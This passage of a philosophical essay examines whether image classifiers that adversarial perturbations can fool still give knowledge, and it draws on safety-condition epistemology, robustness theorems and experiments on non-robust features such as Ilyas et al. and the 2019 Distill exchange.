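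The second row should still worry supporters of Vandenburgh's view. The reliability of the "harmless" label falls by less than half a percentage point, but the number of malicious files that get through rises more than ninefold, to nearly half of them. That increase matters to an organisation that a single malicious file could ruin. The label is nearly always right mainly because nearly all the files are harmless. The safety condition covers how often users can believe a label, but not how much damage attackers can do.

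The share of altered files can also change because people trust the filter. Vandenburgh notes that people may change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm works, which can undermine its performance. If a bank dropped its other checks because the filter had done so well, criminals would have more reason to alter their files, and the bank could move down the table. Users who rely on attacks being unlikely need continuing evidence that they still are, and good performance on last year's files may not provide it.

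### Unlikely is not the same as far away

Vandenburgh's threshold treats an unlikely possibility as a far-away one. Many defenders of the safety condition reject this, and the usual example is a lottery. If you hold one of a million tickets, yours will almost certainly lose, but most people would say you don't know that until you hear the result. Safety theorists can explain this by saying that the world where you win is very close, since only a few balls would have to fall differently.

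Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, discusses Pritchard's version of the lottery, in which everyone has to play and the winner is tortured. If risk depends on closeness, each player's risk is high, and adding more tickets doesn't lower it, even though each player's probability of being tortured approaches zero. Grossi thinks that risk as closeness and risk as probability are both legitimate notions, and that we often confuse them. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, likewise describes safety as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", meaning that it depends on which worlds are close and not on how probable an error is.

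Two attacks can be equally likely but not equally close. In the first case, a criminal has already prepared an altered file and will send it to one of a million users, chosen at random. Each user's chance of receiving it is one in a million, but the attack is as close as a lottery win. In the second case, there is no such criminal, and the chance of anyone acquiring the motive, skill and access is also one in a million. This attack is much further away. A probability threshold treats the two cases alike, but on the closeness view a "harmless" label could give knowledge in the second case and not in the first. Probability seems the better guide for a user deciding whether to open the file, since the expected damage is the same in both cases.

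Small risks also add up. In the first row of the table, the filter labels about 9,806 files "harmless", of which about five are malicious. If the errors are independent, the chance that every one of those labels is right is about 0.7%. Someone who allows knowledge with a small risk of error must say that the user can know of each harmless file that it is harmless, but could almost never know that the whole batch is. Williamson rejects this. He holds that a person who is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by everyone else is safe from being shot, so safety has to mean no risk in any close world, not merely a small one. On this view, a filter that regularly lets through five malicious files may not give knowledge about any of the others, even without attackers. In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio explore whether knowledge can be compatible with a non-zero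 chance of error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they find that counting every highly probable error as close causes this kind of trouble when people combine many beliefs.

Williamson has another way to excuse attacks. He distinguishes the grounds of a belief so finely that someone drinking pure water and someone drinking water with an undetectable poison in it have different grounds for believing their water is pure. By analogy, a label based on an untouched photograph would have different grounds from one based on an altered photograph, so errors on altered photographs would not count against the label on the untouched one, however common they were. This seems too generous, because a belief based on seeing a real barn would then have different grounds from one based on seeing a fake, and the driver would know he was seeing a barn, although Williamson's account is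 supposed to explain why he doesn't know.

He can avoid this result because he never intended safety as a mechanical test. We judge which cases are similar enough to count partly by whether we are already inclined to say that the person knows. This makes safety much less useful for settling the dispute about classifiers, because whether people regard an attack as close will depend on whether they already trust the classifier. The fake barn case is also an uncertain guide, since Vandenburgh acknowledges experimental evidence that many people think the driver does know.

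Using probability instead brings back the problem of how to group the inputs. Vandenburgh discusses an enemy who always sets one particular clock to 8:22, except when it really is 8:22. In a variant, the enemy is occasionally too lazy to change the clock at 8:22. Vandenburgh holds that someone who reads the clock then can know the time, because tampering is rare among clocks in the area. By the same reasoning, if an opponent altered nine in ten of a politician's photographs, a face recogniser could still give knowledge about the tenth, because alteration is rare among photographs in general. That conclusion is hard to accept. Counting only that politician's photographs gives a more sensible answer, but then somebody has to decide in each case which group to count.

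### A doctor who cannot check

On Vandenburgh's account, users can lose knowledge without noticing. The driver doesn't know that he is surrounded by fake barns, and the filter's user may not know how many files criminals have altered. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) focuses instead on the decision-maker's perspective. In its main example, a doctor uses an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will recur. The system is reliable, and the doctor has evidence that it is.

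Schmidt and her co-authors argue that the doctor still doesn't know that the AI system's prediction is correct. He can't see how the system arrived at it, AI systems can malfunction, he has no way to check this output, and the stakes are high. If his belief is true, he is lucky. They defend this with their own version of the safety condition, Safety*, which depends on whether the belief could easily be false relative to the doctor's perspective.

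Pritchard's distinction between actual risk and risk judged from what someone knows, drawn in a debate about asbestos, helps show where the disagreement lies. If a wall contains no asbestos, the people in the house may face no actual risk from it, but an owner who has never had it tested may still be right to treat it as risky. Vandenburgh's condition is about the actual surroundings, like the contents of the wall, while Safety* is closer to the owner's assessment. A doctor in a hospital with no attackers and no malfunctions could therefore meet Vandenburgh's condition and fail Safety*.

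The four reasons do not seem equally strong. If the doctor has good evidence that malfunctions are rare, it is unclear why a malfunction should count as an easy possibility from his perspective. Doctors also rely on blood tests whose chemistry they may not understand and whose results they can't verify at the bedside, yet we usually say they know the results. High stakes are a good reason to get a second opinion, but people can have reason to check something they already know. Someone who remembers locking the front door may still go back to check because a friend's jewellery is inside.

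Their strongest point is that the doctor can't check the output. A colleague who gives a surprising prognosis can explain it, and the doctor may spot a mistake in the explanation. With the opaque system, a correct prediction and a malfunction may look the same. The doctor knows from the system's good record how often it malfunctions, but not whether it is malfunctioning now.

Even if Schmidt and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that the system should resist attacks. A network that withstood every small change to its input could be just as opaque and still malfunction, and the doctor could still be unable to check its prediction. Their argument is a reason not to rely on the system, whether or not anyone can attack it. It would be a reason to require robustness only if testing for robustness gave the doctor a way to check a particular output.

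### What an attack can reveal when nobody is attacking

People who demand robustness can accept that attacks are unlikely and still want to use them as tests. DeGrave and colleagues learned about their Covid detector by swapping markers, although no saboteur was likely to do the same. If an attack can reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong feature, it doesn't matter how likely the attack is.

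Vandenburgh accepts tests of this kind. One of his examples is a classifier that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the background. It could be very reliable in the real world, because gulls are usually near water and warblers usually are not. To test it, a researcher can replace the gull in a photo with a warbler and see whether the classifier still labels the photo "gull". Vandenburgh says that such tests can use inputs that may never occur in practice, and that reliability alone does not capture what they reveal.

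He may not be able to accept this test and also dismiss attacks as far away. If warblers almost never appear in front of water, then the test picture is also far away by his probability threshold, and the classifier's labels are safe. He admits that birds and backgrounds are not independent, but suggests that we may treat them as independent because somebody could change one without changing the other. An attacker can also change an image's pixels without changing the animal in it.

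Causal safety separates the two cases better, because a fault undermines knowledge if it has actually occurred, however unlikely it was. If the classifier labels a photo "gull" only because of the water, this shortcut spoils the label even when the bird is a gull and the shortcut almost never misleads. An attack that nobody has made doesn't spoil the label, because it played no part in producing it. On this view, the value of an attack used as a test depends on how good its evidence is about what produced the original label.

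Sometimes it is not very good. Vandenburgh describes a classifier whose inputs x and y are each 0 or 1 and whose task is to report x. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "x is 1" if z is greater than 0.5. The variable y has nothing to do with the task. But when x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The answer is always correct, and changing y from 0 to 1 or back never alters it. An explanation of the calculation could reasonably list y as a factor, so Vandenburgh warns that explanations of this kind are only fallible evidence of a problem.

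The same is true of attacks. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.4, so that the inputs no longer have to be 0 or 1. When x is 0 and y is 1, the attacker can raise x to 0.4, which gives

z = 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.52

and the classifier wrongly answers "x is 1". In the other three cases, no change within the budget produces an error. A simpler classifier that ignored y and compared x with 0.5 would resist every such attack. The attack has therefore exposed the irrelevant variable, which no test on ordinary inputs could have done by looking at the answers. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the original answers were right for the wrong reason. They never depended on y, and for every input that can actually occur they would have been the same without it.

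Someone with a real ability can also fail under strange conditions, so a failure may be due to the conditions, the ability, or both. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* explains one of Pritchard's ideas with a footballer who reliably scores penalties in good conditions. If the player missed in a monsoon, we would blame the weather, not the player's skill. Pritchard doesn't think that ability is enough for knowledge, though, since the driver among the fake barns has good eyesight and still doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

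To find out which, a researcher can change only the suspected feature in the original input. Vandenburgh's classifier gives the same answer when y is switched from 1 to 0. Moving a gull from water to land would change the label given by a classifier that relied on water. The panda is harder to test this way. Until researchers can identify the feature that the perturbation changed, they can't remove it from the original photograph to see whether GoogLeNet still answers "panda".

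## Theorems on demanding robustness for every input

Hornischer compared a classifier that an attacker can fool to a person who has a justified true belief but no knowledge. The same paper's main result makes that comparison hard to turn into a standard. If every label a classifier gives must survive every change to the input up to some fixed size, then under fairly mild assumptions the classifier can only ever give one label. Other theorems concern the weaker demand that a classifier be both very accurate and robust on most inputs. Whether a classifier can meet this demand depends on facts about the data that are hard to establish.

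### A chain of small steps

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of a room "dark" or "light", and the photographs differ only in brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A label is robust if it stays the same for every change in brightness smaller than ε = 0.1. A cautious user requires every label to be robust.

The classifier labels brightness 0 "dark". Since that label is robust, brightness 0.09 must be "dark" too. The label at 0.09 must also be robust, so 0.18 is "dark", and so on. The eleventh step reaches 0.99, and the twelfth reaches 1. The classifier therefore labels a white picture "dark". A smaller ε only makes the chain longer, so that with ε = 0.001 and steps of 0.0009, it takes 1,112 steps.

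Hornischer proves the same for any set of realistic images that is path-connected, which means that any image in the set can be changed continuously into any other while staying realistic throughout. The result holds however the classifier was trained and whichever features it uses. He points out that the proof resembles Williamson's argument about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If people who feel cold could always know it, this person would still have to feel cold a millisecond after dawn, a millisecond after that, and so on until noon.

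The realistic images might form clusters with gaps of at least ε between them. The chain then works inside each cluster but cannot cross a gap, so a classifier could robustly give different labels to different clusters. Whether pandas and gibbons are in separate clusters is an empirical question about images.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, drop the restriction to realistic images. They call a classifier f globally robust if, for all possible inputs x and v,

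distance(x, v) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(v)

No classifier that uses at least two labels meets this condition. If two inputs have different labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Near that change, there are inputs with different labels that are as close together as you like.

Their example has a single number as its input. The training examples at 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and those at 0.7 and 1.0 belong to class 1. Standard software learned a rule that switches from 0 to 1 at about 0.6946, so an attacker can flip the prediction for the example at 0.7 by changing the input by about 0.0054. A cut-off of 0.55 would have given all five examples a margin of at least 0.15. Better training can move the boundary farther from the data but can't remove it.

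The argument also works for pixel values stored in small steps, as long as the budget allows at least one step, because any image can be turned into any other one step at a time. Izza and Marques-Silva used an automated solver on two copies of each real network to search for two inputs within the budget of each other that received different labels. It found a pair in nine of eleven tests, with budgets from 0.1 down to 0.001, and reached its one-hour limit in the other two. The search allowed any inputs, including patterns that no camera would produce, so the tests confirm the theorem but provide little evidence about the risk to actual photographs.

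Izza and Marques-Silva go further and conclude that any classifier declared locally robust after tests on sampled inputs is "guaranteed not to be so". This is true only if "robust" means robust at every possible input. Proofs of robustness, called certificates, concern single inputs. A certificate that no allowed change to one patient's X-ray can alter its label is still valid even though other inputs lie on the decision boundary.

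They also consider the objection that a classifier will only receive inputs from some limited distribution. They reply that developers must infer this distribution from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that the distribution makes strange inputs unlikely but not impossible. This reply has little force for anyone who agrees with Vandenburgh that unlikely errors don't prevent knowledge.

### Four principles that conflict

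Perhaps the trouble comes from defining robustness by a fixed distance. Hornischer's main theorem therefore leaves both "robust" and "trustworthy" undefined. It concerns "behaviours", meaning anything an observer could report about a classifier's output, such as "it labels this image 7". He lists four principles that seem plausible on almost any definition:

1. Factivity: if a classifier robustly shows a behaviour, then it shows that behaviour.
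2. Robustness: whenever a classifier shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
3. Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, then there is some input on which it is robustly absent. A classifier whose 7s are trustworthy should robustly refuse to label a clearly written 2 as a 7.
4. Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the claim that nobody can trick the classifier into it. This claim holds for an input if the classifier either already shows the behaviour or robustly does not.

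The fourth principle is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't know that it is". Together, the principles imply that trustworthy behaviour is trivial, meaning that a classifier that shows it on one of the inputs similar to a given input must show it on all of them. It follows that a trustworthy label could not have a boundary anywhere.

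Hornischer adapts the proof from a puzzle that Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Fitch got it from an anonymous referee, whom scholars much later identified as Alonzo Church. Suppose every truth can be known, but nobody knows some truth p. Then "p, and nobody knows that p" is also true. But nobody could know this second truth, because knowing it would require knowing p, which would make it false. So if every truth can be known, every truth is already known, which is absurd.

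Hornischer replaces knowledge with robustness. In the brightness example, suppose the label "dark" is trustworthy and the classifier gives it to one photograph but not to a second, similar one. An attacker could then trick the classifier into labelling the second photograph "dark", so the claim "nobody can trick the classifier into 'dark'" is false for that photograph. By Moore-closure, the claim is a trustworthy behaviour, so by countermodels it must be robustly false for some photograph, perhaps a different one.

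If the claim is false, the original photograph's label is something other than "dark", but not robustly so. Both of these facts hold robustly at the second photograph. Its label is therefore robustly not "dark" and also, by factivity, not robustly not "dark". This is a contradiction, so the original photograph cannot exist. The robustness principle already rules out the opposite kind of boundary, where a photograph is labelled "dark" and a similar one isn't.

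The theorem leaves open which principle to give up. Vandenburgh would most naturally reject the second, since he denies that trust always requires resistance to attack, and the theorem then doesn't apply to his view. Hornischer keeps the second principle and looks for a weaker kind of robustness. If robustness is defined by a fixed distance and every robust behaviour counts as trustworthy, all four principles hold and the trivial result follows. He concludes that robustness over a fixed distance, which he calls uniform robustness, is too strong a requirement for all but the simplest tasks.

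### Margins that vary

Non-uniform robustness requires only that each input have some margin, however small. If the cut-off between "dark" and "light" is 0.5, then a brightness of 0.4 has a margin of 0.1, a brightness of 0.499 has a margin of 0.001, and only the cut-off itself has none. The chain no longer gets from dark to light, because its steps have to shrink as they approach 0.5 and never reach it.

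This version avoids the trivial result, so it must violate one of the four principles, and Hornischer shows that it violates the countermodels principle. In the brightness example, the claim that nobody can trick the classifier into "dark" is false at exactly 0.5 and true everywhere else, so there is no input on which it is robustly false. The violation seems minor, because it doesn't affect cases like the clearly written 2, which made the principle plausible.

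Non-uniform robustness is too easy to achieve. The output of a typical neural network changes continuously with the pixels. If the network answers "stop sign" when its output is above 0.9, an output of 0.91 will stay above 0.9 under any small enough change to the pixels, so every such answer counts as robust regardless of how the network was trained. GoogLeNet's "panda" label would count too, because small enough changes, far below 0.007 per pixel, leave it in place. Hornischer admits that a margin smaller than a computer's precision is useless, and that setting a minimum margin brings back the chain.

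Margins can still be useful if people measure them rather than just requiring them to exist. Hornischer mentions averaging the largest margin of each input across different inputs. A user could also ask for the margin of a particular label and judge whether it is large enough for the decision at hand.

### High probability

Hornischer's third version, probabilistic robustness, replaces "every similar input" with "most similar inputs". Inputs closer to the original count for more, and a label is robust if the weighted share of similar inputs that keep it exceeds a threshold such as two-thirds. His smallest example has two possible inputs, a and b. A random change to a leaves it as a with probability 3/4 and turns it into b with probability 1/4. A random change to b gives a or b with equal probability. If a classifier gives a label to a but not to b, the label is nontrivial, and it is robust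 because 3/4 is more than 2/3.

But at b, the label is absent with a probability of only 1/2, so its absence isn't robust. A doctor who needs to trust both "Covid" and "no Covid" would not be satisfied with a classifier like this.

The same difficulty arises on the brightness scale. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and random changes in brightness follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a brightness of 0.45, about 84% of the altered photographs are still labelled "dark", but at 0.49 only 58% are. Between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, neither label applies to two-thirds of them. Moving the cut-off wouldn't help, because the share of "dark" labels falls gradually from nearly all to nearly none as brightness increases, and so passes through one half. A classifier therefore can't be required to keep its label with high probability on every input either, at least if both labels have to meet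 the requirement, but it can be required to do so on most of the inputs it receives.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, propose a measure of this kind. They draw an input at random, change it at random, and calculate the chance of an error:

P[ f(X′) ≠ Y ], where X′ is a randomly changed version of X and Y is the true label of X

They describe a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where different hospitals' equipment adds different noise. Such a network might resist every small change on 80% of scans but often fail under ordinary noise on the other 20%. They would prefer one that gives the right answer under 95% of random changes overall, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

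That is sensible for noisy equipment, but it gives up most of the purpose of demanding robustness. The linear classifier with 1,000 faint inputs does extremely well on this measure, although an attacker with the same budget can flip every label. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a complement to worst-case tests.

### When the best evidence is fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple classification task for which no classifier is both very accurate and robust, even if robustness is required only on nearly all inputs, not every input.

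In their model, the true label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely helps predict y, but the average of all d can predict it very well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03 when y is +1 and −0.03 when y is −1, and its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The sign of the average matches y unless chance moves the average at least three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so predicting y from the sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

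An attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. When y is +1, this lowers the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the rule is then right only about 0.1% of the time. A rule that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn that feature from +1 into −1.

Combining the features cleverly doesn't solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, then

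robust accuracy ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) × δ = 19δ

A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%. In the 99% case, even if all the errors fall on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading, the classifier gets at least four in five of those inputs right, by following the weak features instead of the strong one. Suppose an attacker takes an input whose strong feature is correct and reverses the weak ones. The result looks just like an input from the other class with a misleading strong feature, so at least four times in five the classifier again follows the weak features, which now gives the wrong answer. It gets at most a fifth of these attacked inputs right, and because they make up 95% of the total, they contribute at most 19% to robust accuracy. The other 5% add nothing, because under attack they look like ordinary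 members of the other class.

More data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for one common type of linear classifier, ordinary training produces the accurate but fragile rule, while adversarial training produces the robust rule that is right 95% of the time.

The robust feature isn't necessarily the right reason, as with the hospital marker and the 1,000 faint traces of disease. Adversarial training could make a classifier switch from real signs to a shortcut, or the reverse, and in this model it lowers accuracy either way. A user would have to know what the features are to decide whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

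### How far apart are real images?

Real images may not fit this model. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images from different classes are in four standard image sets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Image set | Usual budget | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
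|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances between training images are 3 to 36 times the usual budgets. Yang and colleagues left out a few images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN.

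Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow perfect robustness. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An attacker who changes an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. If the CIFAR-10 figure of 0.212 held for all possible images, this rule would be completely accurate and resist any change smaller than 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these tasks.

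The proof needs the distance between all the images that could occur, but the table gives only distances between collected images, which can be misleading. In Tsipras's model, two examples from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, because there are so many chances for a large difference. Even in a sample of a billion such pairs, every pair would very probably differ by this much. Someone who measured that sample would find the classes more than 60 times the attacker's budget apart, yet no classifier for this task can combine 99% accuracy with a robust accuracy above 19%. Similarly, two images with thousands of pixels may be far apart only because they differ in some detail.

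Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not show what is true of the whole distribution. They say some dogs may look like cats, but standard image sets are quite clean and mostly leave such pictures out. They still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets, and this more modest claim seems right.

For the same reason, separated samples don't show that realistic images form the separate clusters that would block Hornischer's chain. If a data set contained thousands of photographs of a street, half taken at noon and half at midnight, the "day" and "night" classes would be far apart because no photographs were taken in between. But a camera left running from noon to midnight would record realistic images throughout, and with frames close enough together, each would differ only slightly from the one before. A disease that gradually spreads through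 a patient's lungs could produce a similar chain of X-rays, even if a data set contained only healthy patients and severe cases.

Even when a perfectly robust classifier exists, developers may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a theorem about a family of tasks where one easily reversed feature always reveals the label. More robust features also determine the label, but by a rule that varies from task to task. A learning algorithm can reach 100% accuracy on every task by using the easily reversed feature. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy also exists for every task, but any learning algorithm achieves less than 51% robust accuracy on average. Real networks have had a milder form of this difficulty. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 result in which a CIFAR-10 network had 97% robust accuracy on its training images but only 47% on new ones.

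### Leaving some inputs unlabelled

The theorems rule out a fixed margin around every input whenever a chain of realistic inputs leads from one label to another. Such a margin would be undesirable anyway, because a classifier should respond to changes that matter. As evening falls on a street, the right label changes from "day" to "night", and a classifier that kept answering "day" would be wrong by midnight. Even a perfect observer would have to switch labels somewhere along the chain, and would switch between two nearly identical images.

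The theorems do little to justify GoogLeNet's error. They show that there must be a boundary somewhere, but not that it must lie within 0.007 per pixel of a photograph that everyone can see is a panda. We can still require a fixed margin around clear cases and accept smaller margins, or none, around doubtful ones. But then someone must decide which cases are clear without relying on the classifier.

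The classifier could also be allowed to abstain. Izza and Marques-Silva mention 2021 work by Leino and colleagues in which a classifier can decline to label an input if it can't guarantee that the label is robust. On the brightness scale with a budget of 0.1, the classifier could answer "dark" below 0.45 and "light" from 0.55 upwards, and give no label in between. An attacker could still turn a "dark" photograph into an unlabelled one, because the chain argument applies to the boundary between "dark" and no label, but could never turn it into a "light" one.

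Abstaining does little harm if few inputs fall in the gap and a person can handle those that do. A camera that switches on street lamps could wait a few minutes at dusk. Abstaining does much more harm if many patients have early or mild disease, because the classifier would then give no answer for the people who are hardest to diagnose. An attacker who only wants to cause delay could also push many inputs into the gap, leaving staff to sort them by hand.

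## Experiments on the features that make classifiers fragile

The theorems allow a classifier to keep a margin around every clear photograph of a panda, but they don't explain why GoogLeNet didn't. The attack may have exploited a flaw that played no part in the original, correct answer. Or it may have reversed a pattern that GoogLeNet also relies on in ordinary photographs and that does help distinguish pandas from gibbons. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the second explanation is often right, and tested it by training new networks on altered photographs.

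### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. If the label y is +1 or −1, then

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

where E stands for the average over the data. Usefulness is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. An attacker can change each input, within the budget, to push the feature as far as possible towards the wrong sign:

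robust usefulness = E[ lowest value of y · f(x + η) within the budget ]

A feature is robust if this second average stays positive. It is useful but non-robust if the first average is clearly positive and the second is negative.

In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the average of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of about 0.95, and the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90. An attack with a budget of 0.06 changes these values to −0.95 and 0.84. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness on inputs that have not been attacked.

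These definitions do not mention what a feature stands for or whether people can see it. They do depend on how the tester measures a change. Ilyas and colleagues work this out for data in which each class follows a bell curve. Suppose two measurements both predict the label, and within each class the first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01. The best ordinary classifier divides each measurement's influence by its variance v. Adversarial training replaces v with

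v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c rises with the budget. If c is 0.1, the first variance goes from 100 to about 100.2, which hardly matters. The second goes from 0.01 to about 0.137, so that measurement loses more than nine-tenths of its influence. It is still as informative as it was, but a change that is small by the attacker's measure is large compared with how much this measurement normally varies.

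### Removing the non-robust features

Nobody has a list of non-robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues could not delete them from photographs directly. Instead, they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training photograph, such as one of a dog, they took another training photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the dog photograph. They labelled the result "dog". Any pattern that the network ignores should stay roughly as it was in the random photograph, so it no longer correlates with the label. As a control, they made a second set in the same way with an ordinary network.

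They trained new networks on both sets by the ordinary method and tested them on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. The budgets limit the size of the change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its 3,072 numbers. A budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of about 0.009 to each number.

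| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary photographs | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered by an adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered by an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

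The third row shows that changing the data alone can make an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so ordinary training does not have to produce a fragile network. But the new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one used to filter its data. Part of the gap arises because the new network was trained on filtered images and tested on ordinary photographs. In one test with a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 62.49% on new images passed through the same filter and 48.27% on unfiltered ones.

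Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that gives more reliable results. With a budget of 0.5, they measured a robust accuracy of 18.93%, not much below the original 21.85%. In one test that instead limited the change to each pixel value to 4/255 (about 0.016), it was 12.37%. They also trained networks on the filtered images using methods that learn without labels, and the least robust of these had a robust accuracy of 0.23%. The original effect seems to be real, but filtering the data is not enough to produce a robust classifier. Li and colleagues conclude that the data are not the only source of fragility.

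### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests more directly whether the patterns that attacks exploit are useful. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then altered each training photograph, within a budget of 0.5, to push the network towards a chosen wrong answer. They labelled each altered photograph with that answer. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

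The researchers built two training sets of altered photographs with new labels. In one, they chose each label at random. In the other, they used the next class on the list, so every altered bird was labeled "cat" and every altered deer "dog". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes.

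| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because a network that had learned what people can see in those images would label an ordinary bird "cat" and would almost never be right. The trained network gave the correct label to 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and the next-class label to only 16.2%. It must have learned something that the attack added to the images and that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

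A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, and the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of ordinary photographs and the next-class label to 65.5%. It learned the visible patterns because it had no strong non-robust patterns to learn from.

The experiment shows that such patterns exist and that a network can learn them even when the visible features indicate a different label, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from them. The attack makes the patterns unusually strong because it is designed to make the first network give the chosen label. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, the patterns may be much fainter, and they indicate the same label as the beak and wings.

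### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, several of which contained new experiments. It published the original team's replies alongside them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

A network could learn from the random-label set without using any non-robust feature. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Randomizing the labels removes their connection with the feature, but the attacker can create a weak one by raising the feature slightly in every image labelled "cat" and lowering it in every image labelled "dog". *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a simple classifier on the random-label set with only ten robust features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, which is well above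 guessing, and more complicated robust features might leak more. The same kind of classifier trained on the next-class set scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from the next-class set is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher score from random labels.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, to an accuracy of 63.1%, had it label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. In another experiment, a digit classifier assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels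 classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace's explanation is that the labels contain information about the network that produced them. If a horse on grass gets the label "frog", the mistake may show that the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs. The new network recovers some of the first network's features from many such mistakes, an indirect form of distillation. Wallace regards the experiments with altered photographs as a special case of this.

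The original team largely accepted this description but denied that it undermines their conclusion. They argued that if attacks exploited only flaws, a new network that learned from them would copy the flaws and do badly on new photographs. This seems right, at least for the next-class set, where the visible clues consistently lead to the wrong label. Wallace's unaltered photographs, by contrast, contain visible clues, such as the grass, that a new network can use.

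### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran's comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), is the most important for the question of right reasons. Nakkiran wanted to find attacks that do not use any predictive pattern. He trained ten more networks on the same photographs and searched for changes that would make the target network give a chosen wrong label while the other ten still tended towards the correct one. A pattern that predicts the label has probably influenced the other networks too, so this search should avoid it.

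He then repeated the next-class experiment with these attacks. In the results below, each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels from a network trained on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Next-class labels from that network | 40.4% | 75.9% |

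Nakkiran's attack fools the target classifier almost every time, but a new network trained on the altered images learns nothing useful from them and just labels birds "cats". Nakkiran calls the classifier's vulnerability to this attack a bug, meaning a peculiarity of one network that doesn't correspond to any general pattern in the photographs.

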